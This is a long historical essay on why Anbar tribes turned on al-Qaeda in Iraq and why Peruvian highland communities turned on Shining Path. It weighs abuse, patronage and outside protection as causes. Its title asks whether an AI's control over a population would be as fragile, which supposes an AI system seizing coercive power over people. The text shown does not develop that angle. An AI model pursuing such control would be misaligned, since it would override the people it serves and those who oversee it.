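# When populations turn on the armed group that controls them: the Anbar Awakening, Peru's rondas campesinas, and whether an AI's control would be as fragile

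## Two populations that turned on the armed group controlling them

In September 2006 several dozen Sunni Arab sheikhs met in Ramadi, the capital of Anbar province in western Iraq, and declared that they would drive out al-Qaeda in Iraq (AQI), the jihadist group that dominated the insurgency there. Many of their tribesmen had fought alongside AQI against US forces, and the sheikhs now proposed to fight AQI on the American side. Their movement took the name Sahwa, Arabic for "awakening", and became known in English as the Anbar Awakening. Two decades earlier, peasants in the Peruvian Andes had similarly turned on Shining Path, a Maoist party that began an armed revolt in the Ayacucho region in 1980. Communities that had fed its fighters and sat on its committees formed armed patrols, the rondas campesinas, and by the early 1990s the patrols and the army had pushed Shining Path out of most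 of the highlands it once held.

Both are cases of mass side-switching, in which many people or whole communities move within months from collaborating with one armed side to fighting for its enemy. This is puzzling because a group that can kill anyone who disobeys usually gets obedience, and AQI and Shining Path killed freely. Yet *Al Sahawa* (Knarr, Alford and colleagues, 2015), which draws on interviews with Iraqi and American participants, reports that 18 of the 21 tribes around Ramadi had joined the Awakening by December 2006. In Ayacucho, the evidence includes a 1985 notebook by an anonymous Shining Path militant, apparently a teacher. It is only one man's account, but he was describing his own side's losses. He wrote that nine in ten of the party's fighters had deserted or fallen into enemy hands, and that whole platoons had handed over their commanders and crossed to the patrols.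 *Comités de Autodefensa (CAD)* quotes the notebook; it is the chapter on the patrols in the 2003 final report of Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the official inquiry into the war.

### Control, collaboration and loyalty

An armed group controls territory when it can move freely there, punish people there and keep rivals out. In the summer of 2006, al-Qaeda in Iraq (AQI) had close to complete control of Ramadi. *Anbar Awakens* (Smith and MacFarland 2008), written by two officers of the US brigade that took over in the city that June, reports that AQI fighters moved about almost at will and dominated nearly all the key buildings, including the province's largest hospital. They also buried belts of bombs that closed much of the city to US and Iraqi troops. The police had 3,386 authorised posts, but fewer than 100 officers turned up on a given day. According to the Institute for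 the Study of War's *Anbar Awakening*, AQI snipers also fired on the government compound and the group killed members of the provincial council, until the city's government stopped functioning. A company of Marines still held the compound and a few buildings near it.

Collaboration means giving an armed group information, labour, money, recruits or obedience, whether willingly or from fear. The definition leaves out motive because motive is hard to see. Where refusal means death, villagers who believe in the group and villagers who loathe it will both pay its tax and keep quiet when a soldier asks questions. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of their loyalty, and weakest where control is tightest. This can lead outsiders to misjudge a place badly. On 11 September 2006 the *Washington Post* reported a secret Marine intelligence assessment that US forces could do almost nothing to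 improve Anbar's political and social situation. Knarr and colleagues date the sheikhs' proclamation to three days later.

In the Tulumayo valley, in the Peruvian department of Junín, Shining Path began organising communities into "people's committees" in 1987. It appointed young villagers as commissars and taught the population to lay ambushes and handle explosives. Villagers took part in its roadblocks and sabotage, which made them appear loyal. In January 1990 they set up a system of lookouts against the party, copied from the one it had taught them, and some commanders of its local force joined them. A few months later all 48 communities in the valley had patrols. Some had organised only because the army pressed them and the patrols' committee sent them an ultimatum, so serving in a patrol is no better proof of loyalty than serving Shining Path had been.

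Predation is taking more lives, goods, income or authority from a population than it accepts in exchange for order. The population sets that limit, which can differ greatly from the legal one. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Hatun Willakuy* (2004), the abridged edition of its final report, describes poor communities where nobody else dealt with theft and cattle rustling. Shining Path's harsh punishments, and even its killings of richer neighbours, attracted support there at first. It lost that support when it turned the same methods against respected village authorities and people's access to markets.

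Finally, a patron is an outside power that gives protection, money or weapons to those who switch sides. US forces did this in Anbar, and Peru's army and marines did it in the Andes. Neither was an obvious ally. American soldiers had fired into a crowd of demonstrators in Fallujah, Anbar's other large city, in April 2003, and the commission holds Peru's armed forces responsible for massacres of villagers at Pucayacu, Putis and Accomarca in 1984 and 1985.

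### Anbar, 2003 to 2007

About 1.2 million people lived in Anbar in 2003, most of them in towns and villages along the Euphrates. Nearly all were Sunni Arabs, and many belonged to tribes of the large Dulaym confederation. A tribe here is a network of families who claim common descent, led by a sheikh who settles disputes, deals with outsiders and is expected to find his people work and income. Sunnis are a minority in Iraq, but they had dominated its governments from Ottoman times until the US-led invasion of March 2003. In May the occupation authority banned the ruling Baath Party and dissolved the army, which put many Anbaris out of work. By the end of the year, former officials, nationalists and Islamists were all fighting the occupiers.

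AQI grew up inside this insurgency under a Jordanian, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi. Its leadership was largely foreign, but John McCary's *The Anbar Awakening* (2009) puts the Iraqi share of its personnel in Anbar at up to 95 per cent, with experienced foreigners supplying training, expertise and money. AQI urged local Sunnis to stand together against the Americans and the Shia majority, which was coming to power in Baghdad. Nathem al-Jabouri, a cleric and former AQI member, told Knarr and colleagues that Sunnis accepted the group because they feared an Iranian takeover, and that many former soldiers joined the insurgency because they had lost their pay. Smith and MacFarland call the tribes' link with AQI an alliance of convenience. They add that it reinforced itself, because as US forces killed or captured tribesmen, the sheikhs could provide less income, and AQI recruited from the families in need.

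The alliance weakened early, and several groups tried to break with AQI between 2004 and early 2006, but they did not free the province. By the summer of 2006 the tribes around Ramadi had become passive and some prominent sheikhs were living in Jordan or Syria. In July MacFarland's brigade began placing small outposts inside the city, each with about a company of troops, and recruited police from tribes that showed some willingness. In September a younger sheikh, Abdul Sattar Abu Risha, gathered the others and announced the Awakening. Smith and MacFarland date the meeting to 9 September and count more than 50 sheikhs, while Knarr and colleagues give 14 September and 40 sheikhs besides Sattar; the difference doesn't affect the argument over causes. In October AQI renamed itself the Islamic State of Iraq, though most accounts of Anbar still use the old name. By February 2007 insurgent contacts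 with the brigade had fallen by almost 70 per cent since the previous June.

After this, in January 2007, President George W. Bush announced the surge, a reinforcement that eventually brought about 30,000 more US troops to Iraq, most of them for Baghdad and its surroundings. He also announced a shift from large bases to small ones among the population. American politicians, including Senator John McCain, later credited the surge with the Awakening. Knarr and colleagues rightly reject this because the Awakening began first. They credit the surge with later helping to spread the success from Ramadi to the countryside around Fallujah. American protection could still have been a cause of the Awakening, however, because Ramadi had received its own smaller reinforcements and outposts during 2006.

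The movement spread across Iraq in 2007 as the Sons of Iraq, mostly Sunni local armed groups whose members worked under contract to the US military. Thousands of the first recruits in Ramadi, by contrast, had joined the Iraqi police and drew government pay. Sattar was killed in a bomb attack in September 2007, ten days after meeting Bush in Anbar, but the movement continued. A year later, US forces handed responsibility for the province to the Iraqi government.

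### Ayacucho and the central highlands, 1980 to 1992

Shining Path began at San Cristóbal de Huamanga, a provincial university in the city of Ayacucho, where Abimael Guzmán led its split from an older communist party. The university grew from 228 students in 1959 to 6,059 in 1980. Many of them were the children of peasants, and the party's strength in the education department helped it reach village schools. In May 1980, as Peru held elections to end twelve years of military rule, militants burned the ballot boxes in the village of Chuschi. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission estimated that the war that followed killed about 69,000 people, some 26,000 of them in the department of Ayacucho. Of the deaths and disappearances reported to it, the commission attributed 54 per cent to Shining Path and 37 per cent to state forces, self-defence patrols and paramilitaries.

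The party did best in Quechua-speaking communities with poor land, little trade and almost no state presence. Andean peasant communities have their own authorities and a tradition of settling quarrels by agreement, and they often have long-running boundary disputes with neighboring communities. Their only contact with the government was a justice of the peace, an appointed lieutenant governor and perhaps a distant police post. Young teachers and students arrived with a message of equality and strict order, and in less than two years the party had cleared the state's representatives from the Ayacucho countryside.

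On 30 December 1982 President Fernando Belaúnde put the armed forces in charge of Ayacucho, and in January 1983 the naval infantry set up in the province of Huanta. The first well-known killings of Shining Path cadres by peasants happened that same month. Villagers in the heights above Huanta killed seven at Huaychao and five at Uchuraccay, after Shining Path had murdered communal authorities. In February the people of Sacsamarca, further south, got the local Shining Path commanders drunk and killed them with knives and stones. *Comités de Autodefensa (CAD)* treats these as isolated, uncoordinated acts. Shining Path answered with massacres, and most peasants still tried to stay out of the war.

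The naval infantry meanwhile gathered villagers into guarded settlements under "civil defence committees", on the model of the strategic hamlets of the Vietnam War. It ignored farming seasons and feuds between communities, and the results were poor. Patrols of a different kind began in 1984 in Chiquintirca and Anchihuay, two communities in the province of La Mar. They went out looking for party members and forced neighbouring villages to organise too. They marched down into the Apurímac river valley, where migrant farmers grew coffee, cacao and coca, and in June 1984 a regional federation of patrols formed there at Pichiwillca. A year later the federation and the armed forces controlled the valley. Further west, in Vinchos, communities that had sympathised with the party also rose against it in 1984.

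A lull followed. Shining Path shifted its effort to other regions, the army replaced the naval infantry in July 1985, and many patrols fell apart. The second expansion began when Shining Path returned in force in 1988 and pressed the communities harder. That April one of its columns attacked Pichiwillca and lost. By the end of 1989 patrols covered nearly all of Ayacucho's northern provinces, though the provinces to the south organised only in the 1990s, under military pressure. The national authorities were slow to support the patrols. A military directive of December 1989 made self-defence committees part of national strategy, and in November 1991 the government of Alberto Fujimori legally recognised them and allowed them to receive arms. Police captured Guzmán in Lima in September 1992.

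Peru also has a separate movement called rondas campesinas in the northern departments of Cajamarca and Piura, where members patrolled against cattle thieves, generally without firearms. A 1986 law recognised these patrols as peaceful, democratic and autonomous. They did not fight Shining Path in the way the Ayacucho patrols did, and confusion between the two movements has made the statistics unreliable. The armed forces told the commission in 2003 that the country had about 8,000 self-defence committees with 500,000 members, but the list behind these figures included many northern patrols. The commission concluded that nobody could say how many armed patrols existed.

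### Four explanations

Participants and scholars have explained these revolts in four ways. One explanation is that AQI and Shining Path provoked revolt through predation that people would no longer bear. Another is that leaders, above all the sheikhs, had lost authority and income to the armed group and changed patrons to get them back. A third is that people already wanted to revolt, and outside protection determined which revolts survived long enough to spread. The last is that governments and armed neighbours largely produced the militias, with wages, weapons and threats.

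The views overlap, and most writers hold more than one, but they disagree on three points. One is whether the abuse, which nobody denies, was enough to turn the population against the armed group. McCary, as summarised by the blog Musings on Iraq (2009), thinks it was not, and attributes the change to the tribes' revised view of who their allies and rivals were.

Accounts also differ on who moved first. MacFarland told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that his brigade had little success winning over Ramadi's citizens until AQI killed an influential sheikh on 21 August 2006. But in their article, he and Smith wrote that police recruits had come forward before that date and that AQI killed the sheikh in response. The Peruvian record is just as mixed. Self-defence groups appeared around Ccarhuahurán, above Huanta, at the end of 1982, before the naval infantry arrived, but an officer remembered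 as Vic led the patrols' march up the Apurímac valley in 1984.

In Ramadi, troops, police wages and weapons arrived within a few months of one another, so it is hard to tell which kind of outside help mattered. In Peru, they more often came separately. The patrol at Chaca, in the Huanta highlands, defended its village with no military base there, and the army turned away the first delegation from Tulumayo that asked for support. The Apurímac federation bought guns and paid full-time fighters with money from drug traffickers, years before any president gave it shotguns.

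## The view that abuse caused the revolts

The simplest explanation of the revolts is that the armed groups' own abuses caused them. AQI and Shining Path could frighten people into obeying only while obedience kept them alive and left them what they valued most. When a group starts killing people who have obeyed it, or demands things they will not give up, people have less reason to obey, and fighting becomes worth the risk. American officers who served in Anbar and anthropologists who worked in Ayacucho have given versions of this account, though most of them add other causes.

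### Marriages and murders in Anbar

The best-known version of this view about Iraq is David Kilcullen's *Anatomy of a Tribal Revolt*, published in Small Wars Journal in 2007. Kilcullen had just finished a tour as senior counterinsurgency adviser to the US-led force in Iraq, and had spent part of May and June 2007 with rebelling tribal leaders and fighters. Some of them told him that the split began over women. Al-Qaeda's practice was to marry its leaders into prominent local families, which Kilcullen had also seen in Somalia, Pakistan, Afghanistan and Indonesia. The marriages gave the group relatives who would shelter it and, over time, made it hard for outsiders to tell the group from the population. But the Iraqi tribes married their women only within the tribe or, occasionally, into another tribe of the same confederation, to seal a bond or settle a grievance. AQI dismissed the custom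 as ignorant and sinful.

In Kilcullen's account, AQI then killed a sheikh who had refused to give it daughters of his tribe. Custom obliged his people to avenge him, so they attacked AQI, which retaliated by killing the children of another prominent sheikh. Neighbouring clans joined in, AQI tried to crush them with further atrocities, and the revolt spread along lines of kinship. The duty of revenge is important in this account because it obliged a whole kin group to act at once, whereas people who only resented AQI privately would each have had to decide alone whether to act.

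The story has weaknesses as evidence. Kilcullen gives no names or dates for the killings, and he heard about them months later from men who were by then American allies and had reason to present themselves as the wronged party. Other tribesmen told him that the dispute over women was "simply the spark". They also complained that AQI had damaged their smuggling and construction businesses, and they believed that it took money from Iran. Kilcullen wrote that self-interest was the tribes' main motive, so he holds the abuse view only in part.

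The killings in Ramadi are better documented. In January 2006 a suicide bomber killed dozens of men who had come to join the police. According to Smith and MacFarland, this stopped police recruitment for six months. They quote a *Los Angeles Times* report from that June that 70 recruits had been killed in January and that insurgents had since assassinated at least half a dozen leading tribal figures. City employees were afraid to admit what their jobs were. The main hospital mostly treated wounded insurgents, and most residents did not dare enter it.

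On 21 August 2006 AQI drove a large bomb into a new police station in a tribal stronghold outside the city centre. The surviving policemen turned down shelter at a nearby US base, raised their flag again and went out on patrol the same day. Hours later AQI murdered a sheikh who had been sending his tribesmen to the police. It kept his body for four days, so that his family could not bury him as Muslim tradition requires. MacFarland told Stars and Stripes that this was al-Qaeda's "decisive miscalculation". He and Smith write that the murder enraged the tribes and led several undecided ones to support police recruitment, and the Awakening followed within about three weeks. They describe a similar reaction in November, after AQI gunmen raided the Albu Soda tribe and dragged a man's body away behind a car.

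The order of events fits the abuse view well, but only in hindsight, because nobody at the time recognised the sheikh's murder as a turning point. The sheikh was already helping the Americans to recruit, so his murder cannot explain why he and the first few tribes had changed sides, though it can explain why others followed them.

Religion's role is harder to assess. The PJ Media commentary *From the Anbar Awakening to the Surge* (2007) links the assassinations to an attempt to impose AQI's own version of Islamic law. Most of the tribesmen Kilcullen met regarded that version as foreign to their faith, which mixed Islam with older custom. But they had known about AQI's beliefs for years while they fought beside it. By their account, doctrine led to bloodshed when AQI used it to override their rules about marriage.

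### Punishment and killing in Ayacucho

*Las rondas campesinas y la derrota de Sendero Luminoso* (Degregori, Coronel and colleagues, 1996), a collection of studies by three Peruvian anthropologists and an American, Orin Starn, presents the fullest Peruvian case for the abuse view. Carlos Iván Degregori's chapter begins with why villages accepted Shining Path at all. The party's first rural followers were secondary-school pupils, who had more education than their parents but few prospects. One young man recalled recruiters asking whether he didn't want to be a minister or a military commander in the new republic they expected by 1985. Parents who had sent their children to school to understand the world tended to defer to them. Villagers had also long lived under landlords who flogged people, and many accepted the party as another harsh master, but a fairer one.

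The villagers did not accept the killing. At the party's "people's trials", they would plead with the cadres, its trained militants, to "punish but not kill". Degregori explains the plea mainly in practical terms. Families in these communities survived by sharing labour among relatives, so an execution took a worker from many households and left children for others to feed. When he asked a teacher why villagers had begged for the lives of men they knew to be guilty, the teacher asked in return who would look after the men's families. The great landlords had mostly gone by 1980, so the party targeted lesser figures such as cattle thieves, dishonest traders and village officials, nearly all of whom were related to other villagers. After the party killed several cattle thieves at Allpachaka, their relatives turned against it and began denouncing people to the authorities, including some who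 had nothing to do with the party.

*Comités de Autodefensa (CAD)* describes how support for Shining Path gave way to revolt in stages in Vinchos, a district south-west of the city of Ayacucho. Shining Path had been active in the area since the late 1970s. Its first organisers there were mostly university students with political training, and they won enough sympathy that the area became known as a "red zone". Discontent began when Shining Path stopped people from entering or leaving the communities. Highland families needed to travel because they had relatives in the towns, sold produce at fairs and sent members away to earn wages.

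The discontent grew sharply when the party changed its local commanders. It was extending the war to other regions and needed its experienced people there, so it replaced those in Vinchos with local youths who had no political training. The youths used their position to pursue personal and family interests. Andean villages are full of small disputes between communities and between relatives, and the youths, unlike the outsiders they replaced, had grown up involved in them. A teacher from Tambo, in another province, told Degregori and colleagues that young men the party had put in charge there took revenge for old quarrels between their fathers over field boundaries, stolen animals and marriages. He blamed the killings on this.

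Soon afterwards the party in Vinchos began to kill communal authorities and better-off peasants, a policy one local man called "cannibal". The killings set off what people there call the *levantamiento*, the uprising. Leaders from different villages, many of whom had sympathised with the party or worked for it until then, met in secret. They began the fight in 1984 with spears, sticks, slings and a few home-made guns.

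Local commanders were not always worse than outsiders. A student who knew the Allpachaka area blamed reckless cadres from elsewhere, who promised weapons for everyone and the capture of army helicopters. Some villagers found their own militiamen more considerate. The uprising in Vinchos also did not end the feuds. The commission found that the violence there could not be understood without the earlier local conflicts, and a woman from the district told it that the patrolmen had been murderers too, "first as *senderistas*", members of Shining Path, and then as *ronderos*, members of the patrols. Some rebels in Vinchos were defending their communities, while others were continuing an old feud after switching sides. Some neighbouring villages joined because the patrols forced them.

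The revolt at Sacsamarca in February 1983 is a simpler case. Shining Path had worked in the surrounding province of Huancasancos since the 1970s, mainly through teachers at a local school, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Final Report*. *Lucanamarca Memorias de nuestro pueblo*, published by LUM, Peru's national memory museum, describes how the party then took control of daily life and redistributed land and livestock by force. In one case from the province, cadres gave a woman fifty lashes for complaining that they had divided the harvest unfairly, and cut off another villager's ear with scissors. According to Agencia Perú, people in the area began meeting secretly at night in remote places to plan how to get rid of the party, much as the party had met a few years earlier.

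The villagers of Sacsamarca had only knives and stones when they killed the commanders, so neither wages nor army weapons can explain the act. Degregori notes that elsewhere in the province people rose during a fiesta. The party suppressed fiestas where it could, and in one community its members admitted that they feared betrayal while everyone was celebrating. Shining Path took revenge on the province, massacring more than 80 people at Lucanamarca two months later.

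### Farmers who needed a market

In the Apurímac valley, Shining Path threatened people's livelihoods before it killed many of them. The settlers there lived by selling their crops. In July 1982 their federation, which had 106 local branches, broke the big traders' monopoly by starting to sell cube, a plant whose root yields insecticide. Ponciano del Pino, in his chapter for Degregori and colleagues, writes that the first Shining Path cadres arrived that year, no more than ten of them, aged between 16 and 25. They told meetings that the revolution would starve the cities by blowing up bridges and blocking roads. A farmer asked what would happen to the fruit, coffee and cacao, which would rot. The cadres had no answer at first, then told him that the party would decide.

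In October 1982 Shining Path looted the warehouse of the valley's main cube dealer. The big traders blamed the federation for the raid and used it to have the federation's leaders hunted and jailed. The party also blew up a bridge and burned a federation truck loaded with members' produce. By the end of 1983 the federation no longer functioned. The party did find some support among farmers with little or no land. They had less to sell, so the policy that hurt their neighbours appealed to them.

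At the southern end of the valley, in Anchihuay, the party came into conflict with evangelical Protestants, mostly Pentecostals, who made up more than half the families. Shining Path tried to register the young men and women there for full-time service and took people along on attacks. The evangelicals objected that the gospel forbade them to rob and kill. In nearby Chiquintirca, the party killed three communal authorities in December 1982, within weeks of announcing itself, because they refused to cooperate or to make way for its commissars. Del Pino thinks this haste was a large part of the problem. Shining Path's leaders had decided to clear the countryside of rival authority, and its cadres in the valley made demands before they had won anybody over.

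However, the farmers did not rise as soon as the party attacked their trade. Del Pino writes that their first response was silence. They organised only in 1984, when the patrols from Chiquintirca and Anchihuay arrived and found many of them willing to join. The party's attacks on trade are a good explanation of that willingness, but they do not explain why the farmers did not organise sooner.

### Why armed groups prey on those they rule

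In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson argued that an armed group living off a population has good reason to treat it well if the group expects to stay. A roving bandit robs a village and moves on, so he takes everything he can carry. A stationary bandit controls one place, and if he takes everything this year, nobody will plant next year. He therefore takes a regular share, which he calls a tax, and leaves people enough to make work worthwhile. He also keeps other thieves out and may repair the roads, because he gets a share of whatever the villagers gain. Olson used this distinction to explain why many Chinese in the 1920s preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily to the bandits he suppressed.

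Whether a bandit robs a village or taxes it depends on how long he expects to remain in control. Suppose he can seize everything the village owns, worth S, or collect a tax T each year. If p is the chance that he will still hold the village the following year, the tax is worth T + pT + p²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − p). He gains more by seizing everything when S is larger than that. If S is 100 sacks of grain and T is 20, the tax is worth 200 sacks when his chance of lasting each further year is 90 per cent, but only 40 when it is 50 per cent. Robbery yields more whenever the chance is below 80 per cent. A stationary bandit who expects to lose his territory therefore starts to behave like a roving one.

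This fits AQI's last months in Ramadi to some extent. Smith and MacFarland say that the group was under real pressure by the end of July 2006, and it attacked the police station and murdered the sheikh three weeks later. A group that may soon lose a city has less to gain from the residents' goodwill. But AQI had also killed sheikhs when it was winning, and it chose its victims to frighten others out of joining the police. Olson's bandit takes property because he needs income, whereas AQI killed people in Ramadi mostly to protect its control.

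Shining Path fits even less well, because its leaders expected to fight for many years and the party abused people where it was strongest. By Olson's reasoning, it should have protected trade and harvests. Instead it closed the markets, because it wanted to starve the cities and build a new state rather than get the most out of the villages. Its leader, Abimael Guzmán, weighed the war's deaths over the same long period. He argued in 1991 that poverty killed 60,000 Peruvian infants a year, and that ten years of his war had killed only a third as many people. Peasants, Degregori observes, planned around the growth of their children. The party was asking them to suffer now for a gain that might come after their lifetimes.

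In *Inside Rebellion* (2007), a comparison of rebel groups in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru, the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein argued that the way a group pays for its war shapes who joins it. A group with money from minerals, drugs or a foreign sponsor can reward fighters at once. This attracts people who want the reward, and commanders cannot easily tell them from committed recruits. Such people loot, and commanders tolerate it because the looters would otherwise leave. A poor group can offer only promises, which appeal mainly to people who believe in the cause or trust those already in the group. These recruits accept discipline, so the group can restrain its violence, and it has reason to do so because it needs civilians to feed it. Weinstein found this contrast within Shining Path, between its main organisation and its branch in the Upper Huallaga valley, which lived off the coca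 trade.

AQI had foreign money and recruited from families in need, and its recruits in Anbar may well have included the sort of men Weinstein had in mind. But the abuses that people there remembered best, forced marriages and the refusal of a burial, look like policy, and stricter discipline would not have prevented them.

In Ayacucho the party was disciplined and poor, and it killed a great many of the people it depended on. Its cadres often cut their victims' throats or crushed their heads with stones, which they said saved ammunition. This violence came from the party's doctrine. In May 1981 its Central Committee discussed the "quota" of blood that the revolution would require and resolved to intensify the violence radically. The next year the party began a campaign to rid the countryside of existing authorities. According to the Comisión de la Verdad y Reconciliación, in *Los asesinatos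 de Canchacancha (1983)*, its plan for 1983 extended the destruction to traditional authorities as well as state ones. Stern (1999), in *Los senderos insólitos del Perú*, describes the party as almost celebrating bloodshed, which it saw as purifying and heroic. Discipline makes abuse worse in a movement with such beliefs. When one community asked the cadres to spare some accused men, they replied that these were archaic ideas and that they would not ask the community in future.

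In Vinchos, by contrast, the party had no money to attract opportunists, yet it still ended up with commanders who served themselves. It had expanded faster than it could train people, which had much the same effect as easy money does in Weinstein's theory. Ideology explains why the party decided to kill village authorities, and the change of commanders helps explain why so many of the killings looked to villagers like private revenge.

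### Years of abuse without a revolt

The most serious problem for the abuse view is timing. AQI was already murdering police recruits and sheikhs in Ramadi in the winter of 2005–06. The killings broke up a tribal alliance against it, the tribes became passive, and people kept joining AQI. If murder on this scale was enough to turn a population, the revolt should have come in the spring of 2006. Instead, the tribes united after another sheikh was murdered in August, though that killing was no worse than the earlier ones.

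McCary rejects brutality as the turning point and stresses that several sheikhs led the change by taking their tribes into the alliance with the Americans. According to Musings on Iraq, he does not think that the general population turned. This weakens explanations based on popular anger, because a tribesman may have joined on his sheikh's instructions whatever he felt about AQI. The sheikhs themselves may still have acted out of anger, since AQI was killing their relatives and colleagues.

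Peru is a different problem for this view, because Shining Path was often not the worst abuser. Political violence killed 4,858 people in Ayacucho in 1983 and 1984, almost one inhabitant in a hundred. Degregori judges that the armed forces' violence far exceeded Shining Path's from 1983 to 1985, and in many places until 1988. Del Pino writes that the marines and police in the Apurímac valley behaved even more arbitrarily than Shining Path. The main leader of the farmers' federation was never seen again after August 1983, when witnesses say marines seized him. Yet the valley's farmers fought Shining Path and allied with the armed forces.

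The total amount of abuse therefore cannot explain which side people chose. Degregori's account suggests that they compared the two sides, especially on whether obedience kept them safe. In the early years Shining Path generally knew whom it was killing, and a villager who did as he was told could expect to live. Soldiers new to the region could not tell a party member from any other peasant, and they shot at people with dark skin. Many people, notably in the Huanta valley, therefore stayed with the party as the lesser evil. Degregori thinks that peasants had already begun to break with the party in 1982, and that the army's massacres interrupted this.

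By the end of the decade the comparison had reversed. The army carried out its last mass killing in the region in May 1988, when 28 peasants died at Cayara. Shining Path committed at least sixteen massacres with more than a dozen victims each between December 1987 and February 1992, as the patrols spread across the northern provinces. This is the best statistical support for the abuse view in either country, but resistance also caused some of the killing. The party killed many of these people because they had organised against it, as it did with 18 patrolmen at Azángaro, in Huanta, in April 1988. Degregori allows for this, arguing that the attacks on the patrols hardened those who had already joined and persuaded many who were hesitating.

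Defenders of the abuse view explain the timing by arguing that grievances build up while people wait for a chance to act on them. The spark that tribesmen described to Kilcullen is one version of this idea. Degregori gives a more detailed version, borrowing the term "adaptation-in-resistance" from the historian Steve Stern. During the middle years of the war, most peasants neither supported Shining Path nor openly defied it. They did what it asked and cheated where they could. One community told Shining Path that it no longer had a lieutenant governor, the state's local representative, but brought him out again whenever soldiers came. In Acos Vinchos, villagers learned that Shining Path would return the next day to assemble them, so they posted lookouts, who shouted that the army was coming once the fighters had arrived. The fighters ran away and did not come back.

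This arrangement broke down after 1989. Guzmán decided the war had reached a new stage, and the party demanded more young recruits, more food and more help in its attacks, just as drought and an economic crisis left families with less to give. Starn heard about the party's long decline in support along the river Cachi, near Huanta. A local commander there had even ordered people to say "Ay, Gonzalo", after Guzmán's party name, instead of "Ay, Jesús". One farmer told Starn that everyone had supported the party at first and that "all they have brought us is misery". But these villages formed patrols only in 1990, when an army officer ordered them to. By then the army had become less indiscriminate and the party was visibly losing.

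This answer can be made to fit any delay. If people revolt after one year of abuse, one can say they had suffered enough, and if they revolt after eight, that the grievance was building up. The answer is credible only where there are signs that people opposed the group before they had an opportunity to revolt. There are such signs in both countries. Smith and MacFarland trace the failed tribal rising of late 2005 to weariness with AQI's murders, and peasants in Huaychao, Uchuraccay and Sacsamarca killed Shining Path cadres in early 1983, years before most of Ayacucho had patrols. This is good evidence that people in both places wanted to be rid of the armed group before they could manage it, but abuse explains that wish much better than it explains when they revolted.

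The people the armed groups murdered just before the revolts were very often local leaders, such as the sheikh outside Ramadi and the communal authorities in Vinchos, Huaychao and Chiquintirca. Ordinary people lost protectors and relatives, which supports the abuse view. Each killing was also a warning to the surviving leaders that the armed group would tolerate no authority except its own.

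## The view that displaced leaders changed patrons to regain power and income

Some scholars hold that sheikhs in Anbar revolted mainly to recover authority and income they had lost to AQI. On this view, the Americans offered them a way to regain both, so they changed sides and brought their followers with them. Ordinary people did suffer, these scholars accept, but that suffering did not decide which side their leaders took.

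Anbar's sheikhs had long depended on patrons. Myriam Benraad, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris and a former adviser to the Iraqi government, traces the arrangement to the 1920s, when King Faysal let tribes collect land tax and recruit soldiers and police. Saddam Hussein at first tried to stamp out tribal authority. From the late 1980s he instead gave obedient tribes weapons, land, food rations and local police powers, and he tolerated their smuggling. Sheikhs kept their followers by passing such benefits on to them. The 2003 invasion removed the sheikhs' patron, and they had to find income elsewhere.

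### The sheikhs' lost businesses

Much of that income came from smuggling, extortion, kidnapping and highway robbery, and AQI wanted money from the same trades to fund its war. According to the US military's *Study of the Insurgency in Anbar Province*, quoted in Ashlar's *Anbar Awakes* (2026), by the summer of 2006 AQI was raising enough money inside Iraq to survive even if its foreign donors stopped paying. Its largest domestic business was fuel from the Baiji refinery, north-east of Anbar, which it sold in Syria or on the Iraqi black market. It controlled two transport companies that held government contracts. It also recruited an Iraqi officer to bomb a pipeline near Baiji, which cut the legal supply and raised demand for AQI's fuel.

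In *The Anbar Awakening: An Alliance of Incentives*, John McCary, who had served in Anbar as a US Army intelligence officer, treats the loss of business as the first step in the tribes' break with AQI. Musings on Iraq's *How A Change In Perceptions Led To The Anbar Awakening* (2009) recounts his best evidence against the abuse view, which concerns the Albu Fahad tribe. In December 2005 AQI killed the tribe's leader, Sheikh Naser al-Miklif, after he had met the US ambassador to discuss cooperation. Captured letters showed that the tribe's sheikhs then went to AQI and pledged their loyalty, although several reports later said that the murder had turned the tribe against AQI. The sheikhs were frightened, so their pledge is weak evidence of what they wanted, but the murder clearly did not make them fight.

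McCary argues that the sheikhs then came to see AQI as a rival for control of the province and the Americans as a possible support for tribal authority. Their view of the Americans changed partly because American politicians were debating whether to withdraw from Iraq before the congressional elections of November 2006. Some sheikhs concluded that the Americans would leave sooner or later, which made them less of a threat than an ally who meant to stay and govern. McCary also cites AQI's announcement that Anbar belonged to its new Islamic State of Iraq. But AQI made it on 15 October, a month after Sattar announced the Awakening, so it can only have influenced tribes that joined later.

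The Albu Mahal, a tribe around al-Qaim on the Syrian border, fit this account best. Carter Malkasian, who advised the US Marines in Anbar in 2004–05 and again in 2006, reports in *A Thin Blue Line in the Sand* (2007) that AQI interfered with the tribe's control of the black market in 2005 and moved into its territory. The tribe fought back, and the government later let its men fill the local army brigade and run smuggling operations into Syria. Jon Lindsay and Austin Long, who both worked in Anbar during the war, give the same motive in *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq* (2013), an exchange of letters in *International Security*. They add that other sheikhs noticed how the Albu Mahal had used American firepower for their own political ends.

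Sattar's motives are harder to separate. Benraad describes him as a minor sheikh known for running a gang of highway bandits. AQI tried to take over his operation, and in 2005 he sought an alliance against it with the Islamic Army, a nationalist insurgent group. The alliance failed, and AQI killed his father and several of his brothers. Malkasian writes that after Sattar announced the Awakening, the government ignored his return to crime on the highways near Ramadi. At the end of October 2006, the interior ministry gave him authority over security in Anbar and allowed his movement three battalions totaling 2,250 men. These rewards do not prove that he changed sides to get them, since a man avenging his father would have accepted them too.

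### An opening for minor families

If AQI was robbing sheikhs all over Anbar, the robbery doesn't explain why a minor one led the revolt. Malkasian's explanation is that the greater sheikhs were not available to lead it. Some had fled to Jordan. Others supported nationalist insurgents or were too frightened to be seen with Americans, according to *#Reviewing Illusions of Victory*, The Strategy Bridge's review of Malkasian's 2017 book on the Awakening. A minor family that defeated AQI could therefore gain a rank it could never have reached in peacetime.

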